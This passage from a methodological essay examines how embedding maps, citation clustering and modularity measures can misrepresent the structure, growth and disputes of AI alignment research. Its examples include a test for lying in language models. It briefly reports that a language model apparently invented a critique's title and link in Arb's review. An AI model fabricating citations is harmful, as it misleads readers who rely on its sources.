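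On the map, the foundations cluster lay apart from agent alignment and tool alignment. Kirchner and colleagues took this as support for an existing complaint that foundations research is insular, depends on a few people and has too little contact with applied work. The outlet and authorship figures support the claim that it depends on a few people. The gap on the map is much weaker evidence of a lack of contact, because distance on the map reflects differences in wording. Someone who proves theorems about idealised agents will use different words from someone who trains neural networks, even if the two talk every day. The team acknowledged that differences in format between forum posts and papers might bias the embedding, and those differences would push a cluster made up mostly of posts away from the others.

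Kirchner and colleagues warn that texts with similar embeddings need not share a method or a research agenda. Two posts on reward hacking might use much the same vocabulary, and so fall in the same cluster, even though one author wants to fix the reward signal and the other thinks nobody should build systems that pursue rewards.

They also discuss whether alignment research still lacks a paradigm. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used the word for the problems, methods and model solutions that researchers in a mature science share. Before a science has a paradigm, rival schools each rebuild the field from their own starting points. Alignment research could form five clusters with or without a paradigm. Organic chemists and physical chemists write very differently, and nobody concludes from this that chemistry lacks a paradigm. To find out whether alignment has one, it would help to know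 whether researchers in the foundations cluster and the tool cluster accept the same things as results, which we can't learn from how similar their wording is.

### A false decline after 2019

When the team counted texts by year, the number of forum posts rose quickly, but the number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to fall after 2019. This surprised them, and they suspected that they had missed recent papers. Their main bibliography dated from early 2020, and their strict criteria for adding anything newer would have kept the counts for later years low.

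To check, they trained a classifier to tell the alignment papers in their collection from the other papers that those papers cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one random paper from each group, it scores the alignment paper higher three times out of four. Guessing would be right half the time. The test was fairly hard because researchers tend to cite papers on neighbouring subjects.

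The team then collected the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and used the classifier to score each one from 0 to 1. They checked how forum posts scored and skimmed some of the papers, then accepted every paper that scored above 0.75 (this cut-off is unrelated to the AUC, which is also 0.75). With the new papers included, the decline disappeared and the data showed output on arXiv rising rapidly.

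Their explanation is convincing, given the age of the bibliography. The steepness of the new curve is less certain, because a classifier with an AUC of 0.75 makes many mistakes and the number of AI papers was also growing. For example, if the classifier mislabelled 2 per cent of ordinary AI papers as alignment papers, and the number of ordinary papers rose from 5,000 to 10,000 a year, the annual count of alignment papers would rise by 100 even if the true number stayed the same.

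A reader who trusted the first graph could have concluded that alignment research was declining just as it was expanding. This kind of error is even more likely when mapping a single dispute, which has only a few papers a year.

Adding the missing papers also changed the shape of the map. The clusters still lay in distinct regions when the team redrew it, but the added papers filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment. Missing data therefore explained part of the gap that had looked like insularity.

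Even in a complete collection, a topic's share of papers can fall when the number of papers on it hasn't. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They write that research on agent foundations, which overlaps with Kirchner's foundations cluster, "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6 per cent of safety papers to 0.6 per cent. But the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, so those percentages amount to about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

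Even those counts leave out the Alignment Forum, where most of the work on foundations in the 2022 map appeared. They also depend on a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems. The figures can't show whether arguments about foundations have been won, lost or dropped.

### Why opposite conclusions can lie side by side

Programs commonly compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. For embeddings u and v, the formula is:

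cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction, u · v, multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

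A simplified embedding might have only three numbers. The first measures how much an abstract is about lying, the second how much it is about language models, and the third is 1 if the abstract reports that a test works and −1 if it reports that the test fails. An abstract reporting a successful test for lying in language models might be (5, 5, 1), and one reporting that the same test fails might be (5, 5, −1). Their cosine similarity is 49/51, or about 0.96. A third abstract, (0, 5, 1), reports a successful test for gender bias in language models. Its similarity to the first is only about 0.71. The two abstracts that disagree are much closer together than the two that report success, because most of each embedding describes the subject and very little of it describes the result.

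Real embeddings are less tidy, but they show the same effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about university grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, even though it made their meanings less alike.

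*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test involving negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get very similar embeddings. One proposed remedy is extra training on sentences paired with their negations. This would be of limited help with research papers, because researchers can accept three of an opponent's claims and reject a fourth in the same paper, and a single embedding has to represent all four positions.

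These examples did not use SPECTER, the model behind Kirchner's map. SPECTER learned similarity from citations, and critics usually cite the work they attack. The map would therefore tend to place the two sides of a dispute close together, both because they share vocabulary and because of how the model was trained.

Text methods can also make the reverse mistake and group papers that only seem to discuss the same thing. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied how language technology researchers decide what counts as socially desirable behaviour in an AI system, and checked computed topics against human labels. They kept the 1,089 of 37,260 abstracts that matched at least two keywords, then used clustering to remove obviously unrelated subjects such as medical language processing, which left 790 papers. Three people read all the titles and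 abstracts and found that only 497 were about alignment, so more than a third of the papers that passed the automatic filters were irrelevant.

The annotators recorded what each of the 281 papers that fit the study's question was trying to align a system to. The most common label was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska also used a program to sort the abstracts into ten topics by their characteristic words. The topics broadly matched the human labels, but some mismatches arose because papers used the same keyword with different meanings or left out the key term. The annotators found that the use of words like "values", "safety" and "fairness" varied a lot.

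This limits what a text map can show about both agreement and disagreement. Authors who seem to disagree about whether a model has learned human values may mean different things by "values", as with "bias" in CSET's keyword study. Growing similarity between texts is also hard to interpret. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that AI safety and AI ethics texts were becoming more alike, but noted that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform.

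### Another corpus, another field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) mapped a very different set of texts. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023, combining terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by snowball sampling, following citations outwards from eleven influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates.

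Their map links terms instead of papers. Two terms are joined if they appear in the same title or abstract, and a term counts once per paper however often the author repeats it. The terms formed four clusters:

- the motives for safety work and its effects on people and society
- safe reinforcement learning, in which a system must stay within limits while it learns
- supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, with an emphasis on coping with noisy data
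- adversarial attacks and defences

None of these resembles alignment foundations. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh separately sorted the papers by the kind of risk they addressed, noise and outliers in data were the most common of eight kinds and undesirable behaviour was the least common. Their examples of undesirable behaviour include a well-known paper on corrigibility, a topic that a reader of the 2022 map would place much closer to the centre of the field.

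The difference comes largely from the choice of texts. Three quarters of Kirchner's texts were forum posts, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forums and included arXiv papers only through snowball sampling. They state both limits and describe the forums as central to discussion in certain communities.

Some people see AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use their map to argue against this view. They object that it shuts out researchers with other concerns, and they present the four clusters as a strong reason to see AI safety as a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety. Their review does establish that a good deal of published safety work deals with everyday failures, but it can't establish how large a part of the field this is, because the review excludes the places where people on the other side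 do much of their writing. Anyone mapping the field has to decide what belongs in it before collecting papers, and the two sides disagree about that.

### Lists made by language models and people

Volunteers now maintain Kirchner's collection as the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which has grown to 14,271 documents and includes blogs, newsletters and video channels as well as papers. According to its description, posts from LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Alignment Forum, give too much weight to doom and existential risk. A new map of the whole dataset would have the same emphasis.

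Language models make it practical to read far more papers than a team of annotators could. One recent database of safety papers published since 2020 began with about 350 that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had helped to find. Its maker gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read and summarised the ones it was confident were about AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. It is useful for finding papers on a technique, but it is a poor guide to fragmentation because the search misses groups of researchers who never cite the original 350 papers, and those are the groups that someone looking for a split would want to find.

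Arb Research, a research consultancy, tried automated clustering for its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* and rejected it. The review sorts about 800 links, covering the year to 30 November 2025, into research agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the clustering "wasn't very good", and asking a language model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers also gave poor results. Language models helped filter more than 3,000 candidate links but left systematic gaps, and people ended up going through the filtered links by hand.

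Arb gives no measurements, so this is weak evidence against clustering in general. Arb's aim was also unusually hard for a text method. What Arb calls an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and abstracts rarely mention the last. Arb also wanted about 70 agendas, far more than Kirchner's five clusters. It let a person or paper appear under several agendas, whereas k-means puts each item in only one cluster.

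Arb's handmade list separates agendas known to be inactive, which it puts in a "graveyard", from agendas and organisations that are still active but published nothing that year. A program working only from published text could not make this distinction. For most agendas without public output, the team asked the people involved whether it had missed anything. Agent foundations, which had almost vanished as a share of conference papers, is on the main list with ten outputs.

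Arb also searched for critiques of each agenda, which a map of disputes would need most. It found technical critiques somewhat rare and warned that its coverage of them was probably very incomplete. At least one listed critique did not exist. A commenter on the review pointed out that the critique listed for his own group's agenda had an invented title and a placeholder link, apparently written by a language model.

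## How much do the clusters depend on the method, the sources and the date?

CSET's citation clusters and Kirchner's text clusters divided the field differently, but they also covered different papers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Isolating it requires running many algorithms on the same set of papers. Šubelj and colleagues tried 30 clustering methods on citation networks from the Web of Science, a large commercial database. The networks ranged from about 2,000 papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of research, to 11 million papers from all of science.

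### Thirty methods, one set of papers

Their fullest comparison used 32,628 papers on library and information science. These are the results for six of the methods:

| Method | Clusters | Citations that stay inside a cluster | Difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | 488 | 84.5% | 0.19 |
| BPA | 1,002 | 86.2% | 0.21 |
| Infomap | 1,871 | 61.5% | 0.13 |
| OSLOM | 1,914 | 45.9% | 0.36 |
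| Graclus | 2,175 | 29.2% | 0.42 |
| COPRA | 3,826 | 84.9% | 0.22 |

The last column compares two runs of the same method on the same papers. It measures how uncertain a paper's cluster in one run remains when you know its cluster in the other. The value is the sum of this uncertainty in both directions, scaled so that 0 means identical groupings and 1 is the maximum.

The third column matters most for fragmentation. The share of citations that cross between clusters could serve as a measure of how divided a field is, but for the same citations that share is about 16 per cent with Louvain and about 71 per cent with Graclus.

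Stability can also be a misleading sign of quality. A method called Links gave almost the same clusters after the team randomly rewired 30 per cent of the network, but only because it puts most papers into a few giant clusters, which show little about how the papers differ.

Two of the team, van Eck and Waltman, then examined how the methods had divided their own field, scientometrics. One version of Graclus spread the literature on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, over four clusters. They could defend a separate cluster for the index's mathematical properties, but the other three covered much the same topics. BPA put 3,808 papers, essentially all of scientometrics, into one cluster. Louvain gave a suitable level of detail only at a resolution setting of 10, and even then some of its larger clusters had no recognisable topic beyond a country or region, such as China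 or Africa.

The researchers preferred Infomap and Metimap, a faster related method. Infomap simulates a reader following citations at random from paper to paper, and groups together papers among which that reader would stay for a long time. Even so, in clusters of fewer than 100 papers, often about a quarter had little to do with the main topic. Most disputes in AI safety would form clusters of about that size.

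This was the judgement of two people on one small field, and they warn that other experts might disagree. The team also left nearly every method on its default settings, so some might do better with tuning.

### How a large network hides a small group

Modularity can merge small neighbouring groups, as in the ring of 16 described earlier, and the risk grows with the size of the network. Take two groups whose papers have total degrees of K₁ and K₂, with ℓ links between them. By the formula for Q given earlier, merging the two groups changes the score by:

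ΔQ = ℓ/m − γK₁K₂/(2m²)

Merging therefore raises the score whenever ℓ is greater than γK₁K₂/(2m). Here m is the number of links in the whole network, including links between papers unrelated to either group.

Suppose the defenders and critics of a test for lying form two camps, each with a total degree of 200, and γ is 1. In a network of 2,000 links, the threshold is 200 × 200 / 4,000 = 10, so the camps stay apart unless more than ten links join them. In the library-science network, which has 131,989 links, the threshold is about 0.15, so a single link is enough to merge them. The camps and their citations are the same in both cases, so adding papers on other subjects can be enough to merge the camps.

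Maximising modularity can't find more than √(2m) groups in a connected network of m links, however clear the groups are. This is known as the resolution limit (Peixoto, 2021, *Modularity maximization considered harmful*). Peixoto built an artificial network with 30 groups, and the method found only 18 because it merged several pairs. When he added one larger group to a similar network, the method merged small groups and split the large one into several pieces. Raising the resolution parameter, γ, helps to separate the small groups but breaks up the large ones further, and Peixoto considers the parameter generally ineffective as a cure.

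### Groups that do not exist

The same method, modularity maximisation, also finds groups where none exist. Peixoto generated random networks of 1,000 nodes with five links per node. A random division into 15 groups had a modularity close to zero, but the division that maximised modularity scored far higher, and its 15 groups looked quite convincing.

The null model in the formula gives a fair comparison only for a grouping that someone chose before looking at the links. A program that searches through a vast number of groupings and keeps the best one will pick up patterns that arose by chance. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, but that doesn't show that this person's coin is biased.

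Peixoto then shuffled the links in 263 real networks while keeping each node's number of links. The number of groups the method found in a shuffled network correlated strongly with the number it had found in the original. The number of clusters on a map is therefore poor evidence of how divided a field is.

CSET's large clusters can still reflect real areas of research. Research on adversarial examples plainly exists, and people read the papers to check. The risk of finding false groups is greater when an analyst uses the program to look for camps among 200 papers about one question, because it will probably return some whether or not they exist. A sensible precaution is to shuffle the links many times, run the same program on each shuffled copy and check whether the real network scores clearly higher. If it does, the groups are probably real, though they may be topics rather than camps.

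### Repeated runs, models and expert readers

Many clustering programs make random choices, so the easiest check is to run them again. ETO runs the Leiden algorithm five times with different random seeds. If two papers linked by a citation share a cluster in fewer than three runs, ETO treats the link as unstable and leaves it out of the final clustering. With unstable links removed, an average of fewer than 1 per cent of articles switch clusters between runs.

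That is a good result for someone who wants a dependable index of subjects. But ETO's rule also removes citations that cross between clusters in all five runs, and these could easily include citations from one camp to another. Measuring how much two groups cite each other therefore requires the full set of citations.

Consensus clustering combines the runs instead. In the version tested by Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, the analyst:

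1. runs the algorithm many times on the network
2. records, for every pair of papers, the share of runs that put them in the same cluster
3. sets any share below a chosen threshold to zero
4. treats the remaining shares as the links of a new network and clusters that many times
5. repeats from step 2 until all the runs agree.

If papers 1 and 2 share a cluster in all ten runs, their new link has a strength of 1. If papers 2 and 3 share a cluster in only four runs, their link has a strength of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

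Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested consensus clustering on artificial networks with known groups, combining 150 runs each time. For all four algorithms in the main test, including Louvain, the consensus was closer to the true groups than the average single run. Combining runs can also ease the resolution limit, because a program may merge a small group with one neighbour in one run and a different neighbour in the next, and the threshold removes both mergers. But the consensus will still merge the defenders with the critics if every run does.

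Peixoto, who develops statistical models of networks, recommends using them instead. One such model, the stochastic block model, assumes that every paper belongs to a hidden group and that the chance of a link between two papers depends on their groups. The program looks for the grouping that best accounts for the links, and adds a group only if the improvement justifies the added complexity. This guards against finding groups in noise, and in Peixoto's test the method recovered all 30 groups. It can also give several plausible groupings when the data don't support a single one.

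A block model can find groups that modularity can't. Suppose ten critics all cite the same ten papers by defenders but never cite one another. Modularity rewards links inside a group, so grouping these critics together would not raise the score. A block model could group them because their links follow the same pattern.

The correct clusters in an artificial network are known because someone built them in, but a real literature has no such answer to check against. Fortunato and Hric call the problem of finding clusters ill-defined because there is no universal definition of a cluster, and so no agreed test for one. Expert readers are therefore an important check.

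In *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (2020), Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues combined expert reading with a comparison of two algorithms. They clustered 2.16 million articles, made up of immunology papers from 1985 to 1995 and the papers linked to them by citation. They compared pairs of clusters using the Jaccard index, the number of papers in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. An influenza cluster had 190 papers under one algorithm and 194 under the other, with an index of 0.96. But only 22 per cent of the 16,909 medium-sized clusters had a counterpart with an index above 0.9.

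Two team members, both specialists in running peer review, read the titles and abstracts in 100 of the first algorithm's clusters. They found a single clear theme in 77, a moderate one in 18 and a poor one in 5. They each read different clusters, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

Of the 77 clearly themed clusters, 35 had a close match under the second algorithm. In 25 of those 35 matches, the second algorithm's cluster contained no citations between its own papers. The team traced this to heavily cited papers missing from those clusters. An expert can therefore see one clear subject in a set of papers that never cite one another, so a well-labelled cluster does not necessarily represent a group of researchers who respond to each other's work.

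### What citation databases leave out

CSET's safety brief drew on six sources: Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, arXiv and Papers With Code. They cover a large amount of formal research, but none is an index of forums, blogs or company websites.

Suppose an AI company reports on its website that a test for lying works. A critic attacks the report in a forum post, and the company replies in the comments. Eight months later, a conference paper discusses the exchange and cites three web pages. If a database leaves out those pages, a map based on it will show only the conference paper, and nobody else will seem to study the subject.

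If the critics publish only in blog posts, a map that omits those posts may seem to show agreement. Losing even a few documents matters too. IAPS included only 80 papers in its review of research on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Losing ten of them would remove an eighth of the three companies' papers in that review.

A narrow corpus also loses more of the papers that the database does have, because more of their references lead outside the corpus. This would affect a corpus about one dispute, which would be very narrow. Šubelj and colleagues discarded 25 per cent of the library-science papers because they had no link to any other paper, but only 6 per cent of the papers in the network for all of science.

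Hyperlinks can replace some of the missing citations. A program can collect the links between posts, with their dates and surrounding sentences. When a post links to an arXiv page, the program can match that link to the paper's record in a database. In the example above, the links would connect the critic's attack to the company's report, and both to the conference paper.

Links can't fully replace references. Bloggers have no convention requiring them to link to the earlier work they build on or dispute, so a missing link is less informative than a missing reference. Many links lead to a definition, an event or a joke. Authors can edit posts years later, so a post dated 2023 may link to a 2026 reply. And the company's reply in the comments may contain no link at all, because readers can already see what it is replying to. A map of the forum would need to treat each comment as a document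 and record which comment it answers.

### How long a new dispute takes to appear

Citations also arrive late. If a paper comes out in January and its first critic publishes in October, any map drawn between those dates shows it as undisputed. ETO advises caution with the latest one to two years of its map's data because its sources take time to add new publications.

ETO's rules for keeping the clusters stable add a much longer delay. An article helps to define the clusters only if it meets one of two conditions:

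- it is more than four years old and cites at least ten other articles
- it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one article and has at least one citation itself.

ETO last computed the clusters in 2025, so articles published after about the end of 2022 did not help define them. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly all the research on how modern chatbots behave is in clusters whose boundaries come from older work. A dispute that began in 2024 can't have its own cluster on this map, however many papers discuss it.

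### When the map changes

CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had identified their safety clusters but before they published the brief, so the clusters they described no longer existed in the same form when it came out. The brief lists the most similar new cluster for each one. For example, the large cluster on adversarial examples, #3735, corresponds to #2381 on the rebuilt map, the number Toney and Probasco later used. CSET calls the matches fairly similar, but its tables don't show how many papers each pair shares.

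The map has changed again since then. ETO's change log lists a November 2023 update that followed changes to the underlying corpus, and its December 2025 entry records the addition of text similarity. The current version has just over half as many clusters as the one Toney and Probasco used. The sources have also changed. The 2022 brief drew on China National Knowledge Infrastructure, but the current map leaves out publications available only in China-based journals.

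Each of these changes breaks a time series. If a cluster has 100 papers on the old map and its closest match has 150 on the new one, the two counts alone don't show whether the increase came from new research, from papers that moved over from other clusters, or from new sources.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato's method for matching clusters over time uses the Jaccard index and ignores papers that appear in only one version. Suppose old cluster A has 100 papers, 10 of which have since dropped out of the database. New cluster B has 150 papers, 40 of which appeared after the old map was made. That leaves 90 papers in A and 110 in B. If 70 of them are in both clusters, the calculation is:

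J(A, B) = 70 / (90 + 110 − 70) = 70/130 ≈ 0.54

A's other 20 papers went to new cluster C, which has 30 papers that were also on the old map. The index for A and C is 20 / (90 + 30 − 20) = 0.20, so B is the better match for A. The analyst must then check whether A is also the best match for B. B's other 40 older papers came from old cluster D, which had 60. The index for D and B is 40 / (60 + 110 − 40) ≈ 0.31, so A is the better match for B. Because A and B are each other's best match, Lancichinetti and Fortunato would treat B as the continuation of A. Otherwise they would say that A had ended and its best match was a new cluster.

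An index of 0.54 is still a weak match. Forty of B's papers came from D. If we apply B's boundaries to both dates, it grew from 110 papers to 150, or 36 per cent, whereas simply comparing 100 papers with 150 would give growth of 50 per cent. To build a time series, it is usually better to choose one version of the map and use it to count the papers from every year. The drawback is hindsight, since later citations affect where the older papers go.

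A more gradual method avoids sudden breaks between periods. Lancichinetti and Fortunato mapped citations between physics papers in overlapping five-year windows, each starting a year after the last, and combined neighbouring windows before matching the clusters. This let them follow research on complex networks as it grew quickly and then split into subjects such as the spread of epidemics.

However, matching can't show why a cluster split. If the defenders and critics of the test for lying shared a cluster on CSET's old map but had separate ones on the current map, they might have stopped citing each other, or they might use different vocabulary, which affects the clusters only now that ETO includes text similarity. An analyst would have to run the old method on the new papers to find out.

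### Paper counts in 2026

Paper counts are hard to interpret even when the map is fixed and its sources are complete. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools helped drive the increase by making papers quicker to produce. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

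Suppose arXiv received 100 papers on a disputed question in September 2024 and 150 in September 2026. The count rose by half, but the question's share of all submissions fell by about a quarter. The question would have needed more than 600 papers in September 2026 to keep its share of the artificial intelligence category. Share isn't a reliable measure of interest either, because it falls whenever authors in other areas adopt AI tools faster.

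Boboris notes that repositories are receiving more submissions per author, so one enthusiast with good tools can now look like a research community. Counting how many people publish on each side of a dispute would be more informative than counting papers, although it would still miss anyone who follows the argument without writing about it.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. Because the limit doesn't apply to every author, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. A team of ten could submit 20 papers a month, compared with two for a critic working alone. If one side of a dispute consists of large laboratories and the other of independent researchers, the limit could change the balance of papers between them even if nobody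 changes their mind.

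## Does the shape of a citation network reveal agreement?

Paper counts show how much researchers publish on a question, but not whether they agree on the answer. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to detect agreement from the citations between papers. They argued that as researchers reach a consensus on a claim, divisions within the citation network matter less to its overall structure. An outsider could then track the network's modularity, which measures how sharply it divides into groups, and treat a lasting fall as a sign that researchers had settled the question.

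The idea that a citation network's shape can reveal agreement draws on an image from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who compared an accepted fact to a black box that people use without looking inside. In this view, each side in a dispute builds mainly on its own papers. Once researchers accept the disputed claim, they all cite the same few papers for it and move on to other questions.

The usual alternative is to ask experts, who often belong to one of the sides. In their project report, reproduced on the website Grantome, the researchers describe their method as unbiased, or at least democratic, because people outside a science could use it to judge the state of a question themselves.

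### How the measure works

The analyst begins by searching a database for papers on one proposition. To study the claim that sunlight causes cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words such as "sun", "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "cancer" and "melanoma". They then linked two papers whenever one cited the other.

Next, the analyst divides the literature into overlapping time windows. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) describes this step and applies the method to a question that came before the US Supreme Court, whether children raised by same-sex couples fare differently from other children. The width of each window is the median age of the cited papers. If half of all references are to papers no more than four years old, the window ending in 2008 covers the four years up to then, and the next window ends in 2009. A clustering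 program sorts the papers in each window into groups, and the analyst records the modularity.

Modularity also depends on the size of the network. If links were random, half of them would fall within groups in a literature with two equal groups, but only a twentieth would in a literature with 20. A literature that adds topics as it grows will therefore tend to score higher. Shwed and Bearman corrected for this by dividing the modularity by the logarithm of the number of papers.

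This crude correction can create a decline by itself. Suppose a literature grows from 400 papers to 8,000 while its modularity stays at 0.6. The corrected score falls by a third, from 0.100 to 0.067, even though the groups are as distinct as before. Comparing each window with shuffled copies of its own network would be safer.

### Spiral, cyclical and flat

Shwed and Bearman did not expect every literature to approach consensus in the same way. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, distinguish three trajectories:

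- spiral: researchers soon answer the first question and use the answer to raise new ones in new areas, as in research on climate change
- cyclical: researchers keep returning to old questions and make little progress, as in research on smoking in the 1950s
- flat: researchers dig in and keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside, as in research on autism and vaccines.

On a graph, modularity in a spiral starts high, drops sharply, and then stays low because papers on the new questions still cite the common core. Research on sunlight and cancer also followed this path.

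The measure gave plausible results for several claims. The citations showed no contest as researchers came to accept that coffee does not cause cancer. The scores showed only a minor scientific contest over whether people are changing the climate, which was disputed much more in public than among scientists. The flat pattern for autism and vaccines fits a literature in which researchers were mostly answering outsiders.

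The measure unexpectedly showed a strong contest over smoking during the 1970s. The researchers interviewed the scientists whose papers had produced the high scores and learned that these scientists had been trying to develop a safer cigarette. Shwed (2015) later found in *Robust Science* that this collaboration with the tobacco industry led scientists toward discovering the dangers of passive smoking.

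This was probably not a contest over whether smoking causes cancer, since someone who tries to design a less harmful cigarette presumably accepts that ordinary cigarettes do harm. The high modularity could have come from a division of labour, in which a new line of work developed its own literature. The score alone could not distinguish a dispute from a division of labour, and it took interviews to find out what the scientists had been doing.

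Shwed and Bearman also compared the scores with the dates of official statements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its 1995 report just after modularity fell sharply in climate research, and a World Health Organization agency issued its 1997 statement on ultraviolet radiation at a similar point. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came out before modularity in that literature had settled.

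These matches are encouraging, but six of the project's eight test cases were claims that scientists had already accepted. The other two, on mobile phones and on vaccines, were still contested. A measure that fell in every growing literature would also do well on the six accepted claims. To rule this out, someone would have to score many literatures that grew without any dispute, and many in which a dispute grew as the literature did.

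### The objection

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as a friendly link, although some are hostile. Bruggeman and colleagues also denied that the groups in these networks were rival camps, or that a lack of citations between two groups meant they disagreed.

To test the effect of hostile citations, they applied a clustering method that allows for negative links to the networks on smoking and on sunlight. *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (2008) sets out the principle that a good group should have many positive links and few negative ones inside it, while negative links should be more common between groups.

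The researchers couldn't identify the real hostile citations without learning the language of cancer research and reading thousands of papers, so they made a random 5 per cent of the links negative and ran the clustering again. They did this 100 times for each year, then repeated it with 10 per cent. Even a low share of negative links could move more papers between groups than rerunning the program on the original network did. They expected real hostile citations to have a larger effect, since these probably fall between particular groups rather than at random.

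To find out what each large group in the smoking network was about, they then looked for words that were common in its abstracts and rare elsewhere. Some groups dealt with particular cancers, such as lung, breast or pancreatic cancer. Others dealt with a gene that suppresses tumours, or with two chemicals derived from tobacco. The groups looked like medical specialities. There could still have been disagreement within each group, but the unlabelled citations could not show it.

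Their last test used a public debate about the integration of minorities, drawn from 149 long articles in two Dutch newspapers between May 2002 and November 2004. A researcher had labelled the 1,779 references to other people and institutions by hand as positive (318), neutral (930) or negative (531). When the team treated every link as positive, they got very different groups than when they included the signs. Newspaper columnists attack one another much more freely than scientists do, so the effect is probably smaller in journals.

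Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups in the procedure. They also called the proposed remedy self-defeating, because someone would have to decide which citations are hostile, and they had designed the method to avoid that kind of expert judgement.

### What a refutation does to the score

The first part of the reply has some merit, because the 2010 measure uses only the overall modularity score and doesn't need to put each paper in the right group. Many papers could switch groups without altering the trend in modularity. Evidence that negative links move papers between groups therefore doesn't show that the trend is wrong.

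However, hostile citations affect the score too. In the two-triangle example from the first section, a second joining link lowered the modularity from about 0.36 to 0.25. Suppose that papers 1, 2 and 3 defend a test for lying in language models, while papers 4, 5 and 6 criticise it. Paper 4 cites paper 3 for background, which creates the first joining link. Paper 5 then cites paper 2 to refute it in detail, which creates the second. The number of papers hasn't changed, so correcting for size makes no difference. By Shwed and Bearman's reading, the lower modularity means the field has moved towards consensus, even though open disagreement has grown.

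A signed score avoids this mistake. One version scores the friendly links and the hostile links separately, weights each result by its share of all the links, and subtracts the hostile part. The seven friendly links still score about 0.357. The hostile link has one end in each triangle and none of its length inside either, so each triangle contributes 0 − (1/2)² = −0.25, for a total of −0.5. The combined score is:

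7/8 × 0.357 − 1/8 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.375

The refutation now makes the two camps slightly more distinct, as it should, but the calculation only works if someone has recognised the citation as a criticism.

Some evidence suggests that hostile links tend to fall between groups. *Mesoscopic analysis of online social networks* (2014) identified groups from positive ties alone, then restored the negative ties, more than 98 per cent of which lay between groups. The groups were sensible even without the negative ties, but this result doesn't carry over to Shwed and Bearman's method, which left hostile citations in and counted them as positive. If hostile citations also fall mostly between camps, they will lower the modularity more than they would elsewhere in the network.

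A dispute about evolution shows how often opponents can cite each other. Rotundo and Ausloos (2010), in *Organization of networks with tagged nodes and biased links*, studied 37 proponents of intelligent design, the view that a purposeful intelligence shaped life, and 40 defenders of Darwinian evolution. They drew a link from one author to another if the first had cited the second at least once. Leaving out self-citations, there were 281 links:

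| Who cites whom | Links |
|---|---|
| Intelligent design proponents cite each other | 91 |
| Evolution defenders cite each other | 71 |
| Evolution defenders cite intelligent design proponents | 86 |
| Intelligent design proponents cite evolution defenders | 33 |

Forty-two per cent of the links cross between the camps, and evolution's defenders cited their opponents more often than they cited one another. About 58 per cent of the links fall inside a camp, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The modularity score for this division, ignoring the direction of the links, is therefore only about 0.07, even though the two camps disagree almost completely.

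In an earlier analysis of the same 77 authors, *Organizational and dynamical aspects of a small network with two distinct communities*, Garcia Cantú and Ausloos (2008) counted 348 triangles, or sets of three authors who were all linked to one another. Of these, 276 (79 per cent) included authors from both camps. Three authors picked at random from the 77 would include both camps about 76 per cent of the time, so the triangles show no tendency for authors to keep to their own side.

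This is partly because of how Garcia Cantú and Ausloos chose the authors. They started from three leading proponents of intelligent design and added authors who cited them, so a biologist who had never replied to intelligent design would not be in the network. We therefore cannot use the 42 per cent to estimate how often rival researchers cite each other in general, but it does show that people on opposite sides of a dispute do not always ignore each other.

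The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the research on same-sex parents. According to adams and Light, several researchers who believed that these parents' children fared no differently from other children cited a 2012 article by Regnerus, a critic of that view, solely to debunk it. So did all the legal briefs that argued for a consensus. Those citations tie Regnerus's article more closely to the rest of the literature.

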